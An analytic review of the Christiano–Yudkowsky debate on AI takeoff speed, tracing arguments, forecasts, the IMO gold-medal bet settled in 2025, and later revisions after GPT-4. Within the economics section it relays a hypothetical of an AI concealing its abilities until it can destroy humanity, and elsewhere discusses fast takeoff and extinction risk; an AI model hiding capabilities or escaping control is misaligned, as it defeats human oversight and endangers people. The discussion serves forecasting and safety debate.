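At first r × I is tiny and ability rises in a nearly straight line, but later it grows almost exponentially. AI overtakes people as the main source of progress when r × I equals H. Ability is then rising by 2H a year, only twice as fast as people managed alone. Christiano said this was the right kind of model, though he expected growth to steepen more. He too guessed that progress would be about twice as fast once AI did most of the work. If AI had been doubling in ability every year, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three, and so on.

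This result depends on r staying constant. Suppose people add 10 points a year, and r is 0 until ability reaches 100, then 5 from that point on. Progress is then 10 points a year just below the threshold and 510 just above it.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky expected something like that second case. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. If there are a million neutrons at the start, then after ten thousand generations there are about 45 if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. He agreed that there was an almost-critical reactor before the critical one, but only an hour earlier. So a slightly worse version can come first without giving anybody a warning.

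Yudkowsky also denied that having 95% of a technology gives you 95% of its effect, or even 10%. He argued that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was a Flyer that flew 80% slower.

Alexander found the reactor comparison confusing, since AI has no obvious equivalent of neutrons escaping. He thought any system that can keep improving itself is "critical" in some sense, and the question is how fast it improves. He also doubted that AI research has the gap Yudkowsky's argument depends on, where an assistant is of little use until it can do everything. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work while the professor solves the hard problems. This is a good objection, but it concerns what assistants contribute to a human team, not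 how well a system would do without a professor.

Cotra stated the disagreement most clearly. Christiano had proposed asking how long any given AI would take to FOOM if left to itself. He thought this time would fall smoothly, perhaps halving each year. At that rate, an AI that needs two hours would arrive thirteen years after one that needs two years, so the slower one would have taken off long before anyone built the faster one. Cotra pointed out that the time for GPT-3 might be infinite, since it would never improve itself. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to something small, while Christiano expected it to drop to something large and fall from there. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

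Cotra noted that Yudkowsky had allowed a couple of years for AI to go from subhuman to superhuman, which is roughly what Christiano believed.

### Why the economy might show nothing

Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, but Yudkowsky thought output would barely react before the end. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year and then everybody to die within seconds. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so faster design would change little. An AI might also hide what it can do. Alexander gave the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, its best plan is to look harmless for a year.

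Christiano and Cotra answered that regulators mostly constrain housing, medicine and similar sectors. They said an AI boom would use chips, data centres, solar panels, factories and shipping, which are less constrained. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that if AI sped up the whole chain of chip manufacturing with no bottleneck elsewhere, that would matter much more to a FOOM than he usually imagined.

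Yudkowsky argued that regulation would keep powerful AI from having much effect on the economy, so slow growth can't refute him. But his argument also implies that AI companies should stay fairly small until late in AI's development, which can be checked against their finances.

### Humans and other hominids

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold was still the split between humans and chimpanzees. Alexander tried scaling it to the history of AI. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI research began in 1955, the same share of its history is about one year. The comparison is very forced, as Alexander said, but going from chimpanzee to human level in one year would count as fast by Christiano's definition.

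Christiano's earlier answer was that evolution hadn't been selecting for science. In September he added that the difference between humans and chimpanzees was probably mostly brain size, or changes that come with size. He said chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals, and primates' brains had been growing unusually fast for a long time. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three or four times heavier than ours. If larger brains easily produced greater intelligence, elephants or large dinosaurs should have reached our level first, because a big animal can support a big brain more easily.

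Cotra objected that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and asked whether anyone had calculated how long evolution should have taken if size were the main factor. Yudkowsky didn't have a calculation at hand. She then said that he had argued for better brain algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. He answered that his model didn't require the later improvement in the same way. His answer weakens the chimpanzee-human comparison as evidence for one decisive late step, because most of the improvement could be much older than the split between the two lineages. He still believed that many genetic changes to brain circuits had spread while hominid brains were expanding.

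Christiano conceded smaller points. His theory took a "modest predictive hit" from large animals that are not clever, and the researcher Carl Shulman had persuaded him that chimpanzees wouldn't have reached space, though he blamed their temperament and culture more than their intelligence. When Cotra asked what would follow if size did explain the human case, Yudkowsky said that intelligence would then be less scary and less dangerous by default.

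### Chess and Go

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed little about computer chess. Christiano posted a list of the best programs' ratings by year, which rise fairly steadily. Yudkowsky would have guessed there was a bump for Deep Blue and another for DeepMind's programs, but he said he had no strong opinions and did not remember anyone being surprised. Christiano warned that the list ended too early to show the full effect of neural networks.

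Yudkowsky had written in January 2016 that AlphaGo beat the previous trend by at least a decade. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overrating the jump and checked it against a graph made before AlphaGo existed. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is the handicap that lets a slightly weaker player compete evenly. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion was four or five stones better than the best program of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computation during play. By this measure, AlphaGo was close to the trend.

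AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned only by playing itself, was another matter. Christiano first put it about five years ahead of the nearest competition. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the stone as a unit afterwards because it made the graph look smooth. So Christiano explained that he was only using it as a fixed number of Elo points, the rating system chess players use, and redid the sum:

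3,200 points above the 2012 program ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

DeepMind had made that progress in five years, which put it eleven years ahead. He subtracted about two years for better hardware and a little because self-play exaggerates ratings, and settled on roughly ten years overall. He agreed this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He had also understated how much of the jump came before the program reached the level of Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in March 2016.

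Yudkowsky was therefore right about the size of the break in Go's trend. Christiano's theory is still consistent with it, because he said that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led. But he gave this explanation afterwards, and he admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened with deep learning in board games. Yudkowsky also said that, even with his theory, he could not have named Go in 2015 as the field that would break its trend.

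Yudkowsky's evidence that AlphaGo had surprised others was weaker than he thought. He recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had gone along with them. A commenter found that the forecast for AlphaGo was 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open the day before the match, and 64% on another site, Metaculus. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant proven superforecasters, not everyone on those sites. AlphaGo's earlier victory over the European champion was a better example of a surprise. In 2014 Bostrom had written that, at the current rate, programs might beat the world champion in about a decade.

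### Nuclear weapons

Christiano said AI would develop like computers, cars, aeroplanes, solar panels or "basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky was predicting something like the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky accepted the comparison but thought the Wright Flyer would do as well. He said he was thinking of a single invention, while Christiano was thinking of whole industries.

Christiano accepted that the bomb was further along the spectrum than almost any other technology, but said the Manhattan Project still took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. The first bombs weren't a vast improvement in destruction per dollar, and achieving that took more years and more money. People also had to improve the Flyer enormously before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry.

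Yudkowsky had already suggested that some graph could make even the atomic bomb look unremarkable. The bomb looks ordinary when measured by destruction per dollar across the whole industry, but not by destruction per bomb. Which measure is right depends on what one fears. A country deciding how to spend its defence budget cares about cost, but the people of Hiroshima were bombed by a single aircraft. For AI, the relevant question is whether one system can do something decisive, which is closer to Yudkowsky's measure. Christiano's reply is strong on the question of who gets to build such a system, because a project that needs a large part of a rich country's resources is unlikely to surprise its competitors completely.

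In the comments, a reader defending Christiano's side agreed that anyone who knows of a critical threshold should predict a jump. He thought such thresholds were rare and that AI had none. Another reader suggested Sputnik as an example of a jump, because its rocket could deliver a payload much further than before, but the rocket's range was only about double that of a Second World War bomber.

Yudkowsky responded to the figures about the Manhattan Project by saying that he expected AI to be different, so his fears did not rest on the historical record. He added that if AI were just like nuclear weapons or coal, he would not worry about it so much more than about those. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky never seemed to turn this difference into a prediction for the next few years.

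### EfficientZero

In late 2021, a program called EfficientZero seemed to provide a test. It learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, and its developers reported a mean score across games 170% better than the previous best and a median score 180% better. Yudkowsky said that this result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

The first problem was how to measure the improvement. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, considered a 2.7- or 2.8-fold improvement in score large but not crazy. Yudkowsky replied that scores are not very informative, and that the right question was how much more play the older program would need to catch up. Branwen estimated that the version of DeepMind's MuZero that reuses its past games would need about four times as much.

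Christiano went through the EfficientZero paper and noted that a smaller academic group, not MuZero, had held the previous record in this setting. That group's program predicted the game in richer detail, and EfficientZero combined this idea with MuZero's ability to search ahead. He estimated that the field had been improving about fourfold a year, then twofold, and now fourfold again. By his count, 8 of the 27 games showed progress that was both large and clearly faster than before. He put the probability of an event like this at about 10%, or somewhat more. The result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had already tried hard at the same problem and failed.

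Christiano's model predicted that jumps would be uncommon in such a small field, and one occurred. Yudkowsky's model permitted jumps anywhere. The result favours Yudkowsky a little, though it did not falsify either model. Christiano granted that it was evidence for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky's forecasts were "just a bit more spread out". Ngo raised a better objection by asking why DeepMind, which believed that learning from little data was on the path to general AI, had left such an easy improvement to others. If the leading laboratory neglects something it considers important, a crowded field may still contain large gaps. Christiano answered that these Atari tests had little to do with how people learn, and that few at DeepMind cared much about them.

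Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view required the AI that transforms the world to come from the mainstream, and Christiano said that something like that was essential to it. He expected the work leading to that AI to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. He said a big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would count against his view, and that he would be really surprised if the Atari paper proved crucial to making robots work.

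Yudkowsky reasonably argued that if Christiano could discount EfficientZero because nobody made money from it, he should also discount most of a chart of steady benchmark records. Yudkowsky had earlier posted that chart as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. Christiano replied only that most things people work on improve gradually.

### Prediction and hindsight

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whose view each example supported. In his reply to *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had surprised the people who accepted such arguments. Christiano objected that he had not been surprised, and that Yudkowsky couldn't keep calling people surprised without saying what he himself expected.

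Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to claim afterwards not to have been surprised. He asked whether Christiano had said on record before the match that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano offered to search his old comments, and the conversation moved on. The same problem arose with language models. Many people had felt a qualitative change between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Yudkowsky asked what metric would have captured it. Christiano said that developers had spent a hundred times as much on GPT-3, so a lot of progress was to be expected. That is a reasonable account, but nobody produced a forecast in which he had said beforehand what GPT-2 or GPT-3 would be able to do.

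Alexander reports a related exchange in which Matthew Barnett, a commenter, showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. Branwen replied, much as he had in 2020, that such a score doesn't show when a model becomes useful. Yudkowsky called the procedure a shell game, in which abilities jump while somebody points at a smooth line underneath. Christiano then offered to forecast the jobs AI does, the money it earns or any benchmark, and said that if none of these mattered, Yudkowsky should suggest something that did. This offer answers Yudkowsky's charge for future events but doesn't support Christiano's claim to have expected the past ones.

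He was right, though, that Yudkowsky's vagueness counted against him. Suppose Christiano expects a sudden jump in one field out of ten, and Yudkowsky in three out of ten. Each jump is then three times as likely on Yudkowsky's view, and each uneventful field is 90/70, or about 1.3 times, as likely on Christiano's. One jump therefore outweighs four uneventful fields but not five. Anyone who counts only the jumps will think Yudkowsky is winning, so scoring the two views has to include the uneventful fields too.

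Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how far events from 2015 to 2020 would support his view over Hanson's. He counted this as an error, though it made him more confident in the general picture.

### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, the revenue of language models, wages, and the price of computation. Yudkowsky kept declining. "I don't think I know numbers," he said. His theory was about what happens after AI passes the threshold, and before that he would mostly extend current trends, as Christiano would. Cotra argued that because Yudkowsky was much more confident than ordinary forecasters that powerful AI was coming soon, he must disagree with them about something that would happen before 2030. She proposed that he bet on at least some of a group of benchmarks improving faster than expected. Yudkowsky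 feared that he and Christiano would arrive at the same default forecast and learn nothing.

Other tests would have been settled too late to help. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow 10% in some year before the end of the world, but noted that Yudkowsky could not win until everyone was dead. Yudkowsky also expected GPT-3's successors to need a major new idea, so Christiano listed possible changes to the architecture and asked which were major. This test failed because Yudkowsky counted so many of them as major that, by Christiano's reckoning, the field was already making more than one such change a year.

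One of Yudkowsky's rulings bears on whether later training methods count as "more layers". Christiano's fourth example was a model that takes internal random actions and learns from them by reinforcement. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had understood it, but said it sounded large. The reasoning models released since 2024 learn in a somewhat similar way, so his ruling gives some support for treating them as a new idea, though one Christiano had already thought of.

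A few commitments were definite enough to check:

- **Spending.** Yudkowsky said that a single AI megaproject costing more than $50 billion would start to look like Christiano's world. OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre plan, Stargate, in January 2025. It was a plan and not money already spent, but it counts for Christiano.
- **Nvidia.** Christiano expected competitors to erode the chip maker's huge profit margin, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost a similar bet the year before. Over the next four years Nvidia's shares rose several times over, well ahead of those of the chip manufacturer TSMC, which he had offered as the comparison. A single share price is noisy, but heavy investment did not quickly wear down the leader's advantage as he had expected.
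- **Code.** He guessed that Codex would reach something under $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. Cursor, a rival coding assistant, reported over $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025. Doubling from $10 million in 2022 would have given $80 million. Yudkowsky had offered to take "literally anything else but that", and would have done well. Yet very fast growth is not the same as a jump, so the result says more about Christiano's numbers than about smoothness.
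- **Automated research.** Christiano listed things that would not happen before the world economy doubled in four years, or at least not before such a doubling had begun. One was an automated researcher that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. Coding agents can now write and run many such experiments, and world output still grows by about 3% a year. How much human input they need is arguable, but this is the item on his list closest to failing.

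Yudkowsky also guessed at why GPT-4, according to a rumour, would not be much bigger than GPT-3. He supposed that extra layers had stopped improving the quality of the output. Another reader replied that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said GPT-4 would use far more computation. Yudkowsky said that if OpenAI could do that without enlarging the model, it would be a "very different - and unnerving" development. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, so his explanation remains untested, but progress did not stall at GPT-3.

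In Alexander's summary, which largely matches the transcripts, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everybody suddenly dies, so the two worlds look alike until then. Alexander also thought both had fallen into "reference class tennis", trading analogies that can be chosen to support either side. His verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Metaculus forecasters gave Christiano's version of slow takeoff 69%, down about 4% after the debate. In a reader survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky. Alexander cited the survey as agreeing with the forecasters, but its readers ended up on Yudkowsky's side while the forecasters still favored Christiano.

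About three months after the September conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement that would be settled by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. Alexander told his readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened, but admitted he had not followed the argument connecting it to takeoff.

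## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2021–2025

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally disagreed over the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants get three problems on each of two days and four and a half hours a day to solve them. Each problem is worth 7 points, and roughly the top tenth of contestants win gold. The IMO Grand Challenge called for an AI that could win gold.

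Christiano (2022) set out both positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a probability of under 8% that, before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, somebody would build an AI able to win gold there under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave over 16%. Christiano also gave under 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure. "Hardest" meant problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra.

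The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". He instead stood by the claim that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

Christiano, who had competed at the IMO, first said that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. After looking up old problems and medal cutoffs that same week, he raised his probability of a gold by 2025 to 8%. Gold sometimes takes only four full solutions, and computers can solve certain kinds of problem by brute force, including most geometry. A commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad gave the 2015 paper as an example. A program built for geometry and a few kinds of equation might have scored 35 of 42 points on it with no hope of solving problem 6. Christiano thought a machine might well get a paper that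 suited it in one of four Olympiads. He mainly doubted that it could solve the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method.

### What each outcome was worth

When two people give different probabilities to an event that then happens, the ratio of those probabilities measures how strongly the outcome favours the person who gave the higher one. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio expresses this in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in that person's favour.

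Gold: log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

No gold: log2(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure in advance, since Yudkowsky would then get more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated "over 16%" as 16%.

Neither man could expect to gain much from the bet, even though a full bit was at stake. If 8% was the right probability, Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. If 16% was right, Yudkowsky's was about 0.05. They would have needed about twenty independent bets like this one to expect one bit of evidence. Christiano said he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

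In the first version of his post, Christiano also advised observers who had given the two men equal weight to give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if none did. A commenter thought this far too strong because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote, where he said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. He still endorsed the rule in general, but the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right.

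He did commit to changing his estimates if an AI won gold. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, from 25% to perhaps 40%, and he might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds. To be consistent, he should have lowered the two figures to about 24% and 28% after four Olympiads without a gold, so the outcome he expected would barely have changed his estimates.

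Christiano's reasoning about takeoff is harder to follow. He thought a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. Yet in the same post he said the bet gave little evidence about continuity in crowded fields, because few people worked on theorem proving, or about extrapolating trends, because the field had almost no trend to extrapolate. It is odd, then, that a gold should add twenty points to his probability of a fast takeoff. Perhaps he thought it would show that valuable abilities can stay neglected for longer than he had assumed, but he didn't say so.

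### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the systems needed days for some problems. Christiano had earlier put perhaps 20% on a bronze or silver and said that neither would change his views.

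The 2024 result was closer to Christiano's other forecast than the medal suggests. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which very few contestants solved. But under Christiano's rule, problem 3 was the hardest, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems did not solve problem 3 or the other combinatorics problem.

People could also trade on the bet on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, under the title *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The price climbed above 80% after the silver-medal result but had fallen to 45% a few days before the 2025 contest.

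On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5, and two days later Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of Gemini. Each scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold, which 67 of the 630 human contestants also reached. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, within the time limits and without tools or the internet. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company, and the IMO's own coordinators graded DeepMind's. The company Harmonic solved the same five problems with formal proofs.

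The result also surprised many people at OpenAI, according to a researcher there (quoted in Willison 2025). Alex Wei, who led the work, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined OpenAI he had thought a gold in 2025 "really unlikely".

### How the bet settled

Before the contest, Christiano had posted terms on Manifold. He would judge only the 2025 Olympiad, and only an AI built before it. The AI had to earn gold without partial credit, with solutions in either formal or ordinary language. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems. Its developers could run many attempts in parallel if an automatic rule chose among them, but could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would give them the benefit of the doubt if they made the attempt less than a week after the IMO and nothing clearly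 indicated that they had adjusted the system after a failed attempt.

By the companies' accounts, both results meet these terms. Five complete solutions were enough, and both companies attempted the problems and announced their results within a week of the exam. Yudkowsky's looser deadline therefore made no difference, though Christiano said he would have given the bet with that deadline about a 10% chance. Some doubt remains about OpenAI's result, because the company graded its own solutions and did not publish its method beforehand. The mathematician Terence Tao warned then that extra time, parallel attempts and selective reporting can greatly change what a score means, and he declined to comment on any result whose method the developers had not disclosed in advance. DeepMind's officially graded score is enough to settle the bet without OpenAI's.

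Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. This was consistent with his forecast of under 4%, but it did not count in his favor against Yudkowsky, who had not given a number.

The Grand Challenge's open-source condition would have reversed the main result. Manifold's market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on 29 July. Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source condition in 2021 because it could make a true forecast about technology count as false, as it would have here.

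The main market was to resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the bet had settled from their own viewpoints, and hopefully to write it up. The public record contains much less than that. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the market had "resolved to yes, with Paul confirming". In a later dispute about the human range, Yudkowsky cited having won the bet.

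Christiano had said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would still update in the direction he had promised, but by somewhat less. That condition now applied. He had probably made part of the update already, since he wrote before the 2025 contest that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

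### What the medal was evidence of

The bet was mainly about speed, and Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's but not especially bold. One commenter in 2022 would have taken Yudkowsky's side, probably for different reasons, and thought most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, since he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. Another commenter's intuitive estimate of 30% beat Christiano's by 1.9 bits and Yudkowsky's by 0.9 under the same scoring. Early traders on the market had pushed its price as high as 58%. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a wager made at even odds in early 2023. A gold medal was therefore a success for anyone who expected fast progress in mathematics, whether or not they accepted Yudkowsky's theory that general intelligence has a core.

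Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would be some evidence that his own error bars were too narrow, and for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He had also expected any gold to come from something like a traditional theorem prover, in a year with a low cutoff. Instead it came from language models, whose developers said they had relied largely on general methods. The medal is therefore better evidence that powerful AI is near than a win by a narrow prover would have been, though either would have satisfied the terms of the bet.

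The results are weak evidence both for and against continuous progress. AI systems solved four problems in 2024 and five in 2025, which looks like a steady climb, but a different kind of system won each medal. When the evaluation project MathArena tested public models on the 2025 problems, none solved the easiest one, but experimental models then solved five.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even this jump was small, given the problems that came up. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which higher numbers mean harder problems.

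| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | The experimental language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with long algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by grinding |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

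The 2025 paper was one of only two since 2000 with five problems rated 25 or below. In May, DeepMind's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 paper had nothing between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models could solve problems somewhat harder than those. The public model Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved problem 3 and come fairly close on problems 4 and 5, given four tries and a procedure for choosing its best answer.

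Epoch AI also looked at how the models reached their proofs. In problem 1, a person can see that one of the lines must cover a side of a triangle, and that removing this line leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The models used paragraphs of algebra to establish this. Problem 3 can be solved by substituting different numbers, starting with primes, into the condition it states. The obvious guess for problem 6, 4048, is wrong, and no language model found the right answer.

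This is a good argument that the medal revealed no new kind of reasoning, but a weaker one that Yudkowsky was lucky. Cutoffs rise when the exam is easy, and in 2025 the models needed five complete proofs for gold, while four solutions and one extra point had been enough in 2024. Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, since each submitted one answer per problem and left no logical gap in any of the five proofs.

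The easy exam also upset a forecast in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the 2025 contest. The article gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly by grinding through a favourable set of problems. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution. Language models then solved problem 3, which was the easiest problem 3 in years. The article was right that a medal might mean little, but wrong about which kind of system would win one.

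## GPT-4: what theorists and sceptics conceded, 2022–2024

The Olympiad bet took more than three years to settle, but GPT-4 changed some people's minds within weeks. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. At the end of that month, *Time* magazine published an article in which Yudkowsky called for a halt to large training runs, and the next day he gave Patel a long interview. When Patel asked whether language models could lead to general AI, Yudkowsky said he didn't know. He had thought that Stack More Layers would not get there, but GPT-4 got further than he had expected that method to go.

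Yudkowsky noted that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture and might have done more than stack layers, but he did not use this to explain away his surprise at the model. However OpenAI had built it, he said, he now expected more surprises in the same direction. He was "no longer willing to say that GPT-6 does not end the world", though he still gave better than even odds that GPT-5 would not.

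The remark about further surprises rests on a rule of probability. Someone's present probability for a claim H should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next piece of evidence E, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Yudkowsky told Patel he wanted to avoid "predictably updating in the same direction every time like an idiot". For example, suppose someone thinks the next model is as likely to impress as to disappoint. If it impresses, they will put the chance that scaling leads to general AI at 60%, and if it disappoints, at 20%. They should put that chance at 40% today, because if they say 20%, they can already expect to raise it on average. Yudkowsky's position was a real change from 2021, though he gave no figure for how likely he now thought scaling was to succeed. He had only declined to rule something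 out, so a harmless GPT-6 would count little against him.

Soares had already corrected himself in this way in 2021. Responding to a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, he put the probability of general AI by 2070 at about 85%. He said that when he adjusted his expectations until progress exceeded them about as often as it fell short, he ended up expecting a lot of rapid progress. He also recalled that fifteen years earlier people had argued that general AI was far off by listing things computers could not do, such as recognizing images, playing Go and helping programmers. Computers could now do nearly all of them, he said, and the barriers people still named were "intangibles".

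Soares thought good versions of programming or theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". More than a year has passed since language models wrote gold-medal Olympiad proofs, and people still dispute whether any system is general. That is longer than "a hair's breadth" suggests, but Soares did not define "good", so he could reply that the models are not yet good enough.

### The stage Yudkowsky had not pictured

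Patel asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-4 made him expect a slower takeoff. Yudkowsky said he now thought it "a bit more" likely that AI systems would "hang around in a near human place", with strange consequences, and that GPT-4 was already staying there longer than he had pictured.

He then looked for a predictable mistake behind this. An AI always acquires its abilities in some order, so the world was bound to pass first through a stage where AI had some of them and lacked others. He had thought too little about that stage because he found the endpoint, where AI has them all, much easier to picture. He added that in 2012 he would not have picked language models as the route to AI, and that they had turned out more "uncannily semi-human" than he could have predicted then.

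This diagnosis explains more than slow progress alone would. The formula T = W / r treats ability as one number, but GPT-4's abilities were too uneven to place it at a single point between the village idiot and Einstein. Even if each ability crosses its own human range in a year, ten abilities that do so one after another will take ten years, a delay that people miss if they imagine only the finished mind.

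When Patel then asked how his model of intelligence had changed, Yudkowsky said, "Very little." This is defensible to the extent that his theory was about what a complete mind could do, since it never specified the order in which engineers would develop its parts. But the ceiling he had given Ngo in 2021 and his doubts about gradient descent could not both be right, given a near-human GPT-4, and giving up either one should have changed his theory of intelligence more than he said.

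Yudkowsky's account of language models had also changed more than this answer suggests. In 2021 he described GPT-3's abilities as many shallow patterns that gradient descent had memorized. In the interview he argued that predicting people well requires thinking at least as well as they do. For example, a system that predicts Yudkowsky reflecting on himself must be capable of that kind of reflection. He suspected that as models learned to imitate cleverer people, "a new coherence" would eventually arise in them, with aims of its own. He said the logic was not airtight. His reasoning is close to Branwen's 2020 argument for scaling. He still expected a threshold, but he now thought training on text might be enough to cross it.

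Yudkowsky also still expected FOOM. He said it would definitely begin once AI systems could build better AI systems than people could, and it might begin earlier. When Patel asked how long AI would stay near human level before that, he shrugged. Patel suggested that a longer period at that level might give AI systems time to help make their successors safe. Yudkowsky called this a nightmare application, because the helper would need to understand AI design, human psychology and computer security, and people could not check its advice. He pointed out that people had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano and had not settled it, although he thought both men were honest.

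Yudkowsky gave no sign that he thought the danger had shrunk. On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, with Yudkowsky's apparently above 90%. Two and a half weeks later he told Patel, "I think we are all going to die." He returned to the question of near-human AI in 2025, in a dispute about how long AI was taking to cross the human range.

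### Cotra lowers the bar

Cotra's changes are the easiest to follow because she had put numbers on her views since 2020. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", forecast when developers could afford to train such a system. She estimated the computation needed, mostly from the size of the human brain. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast hardware would get cheaper, and how much more developers would be willing to spend. Transformative AI becomes affordable when

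spending × computation per dollar ≥ computation required

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In August 2022, seven months before GPT-4, she moved her median to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, passed the news on, and a reader asked him to add her figure of about 15% by 2030 to the title, in case people concluded that they were safe until 2040. Her probability for 2036 had gone from 15% to 35%. She worked out what this implied by comparing the odds:

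(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

So she was treating everything she had seen and thought about over two years as three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

New models contributed surprisingly little to this. She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance, and the first four were mostly changes to her own reasoning. The main one was that she now required less of a transformative model. She had imagined it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. She now thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could develop the ones that automate science. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and automated AI research made the field ten times faster, it would take one year.

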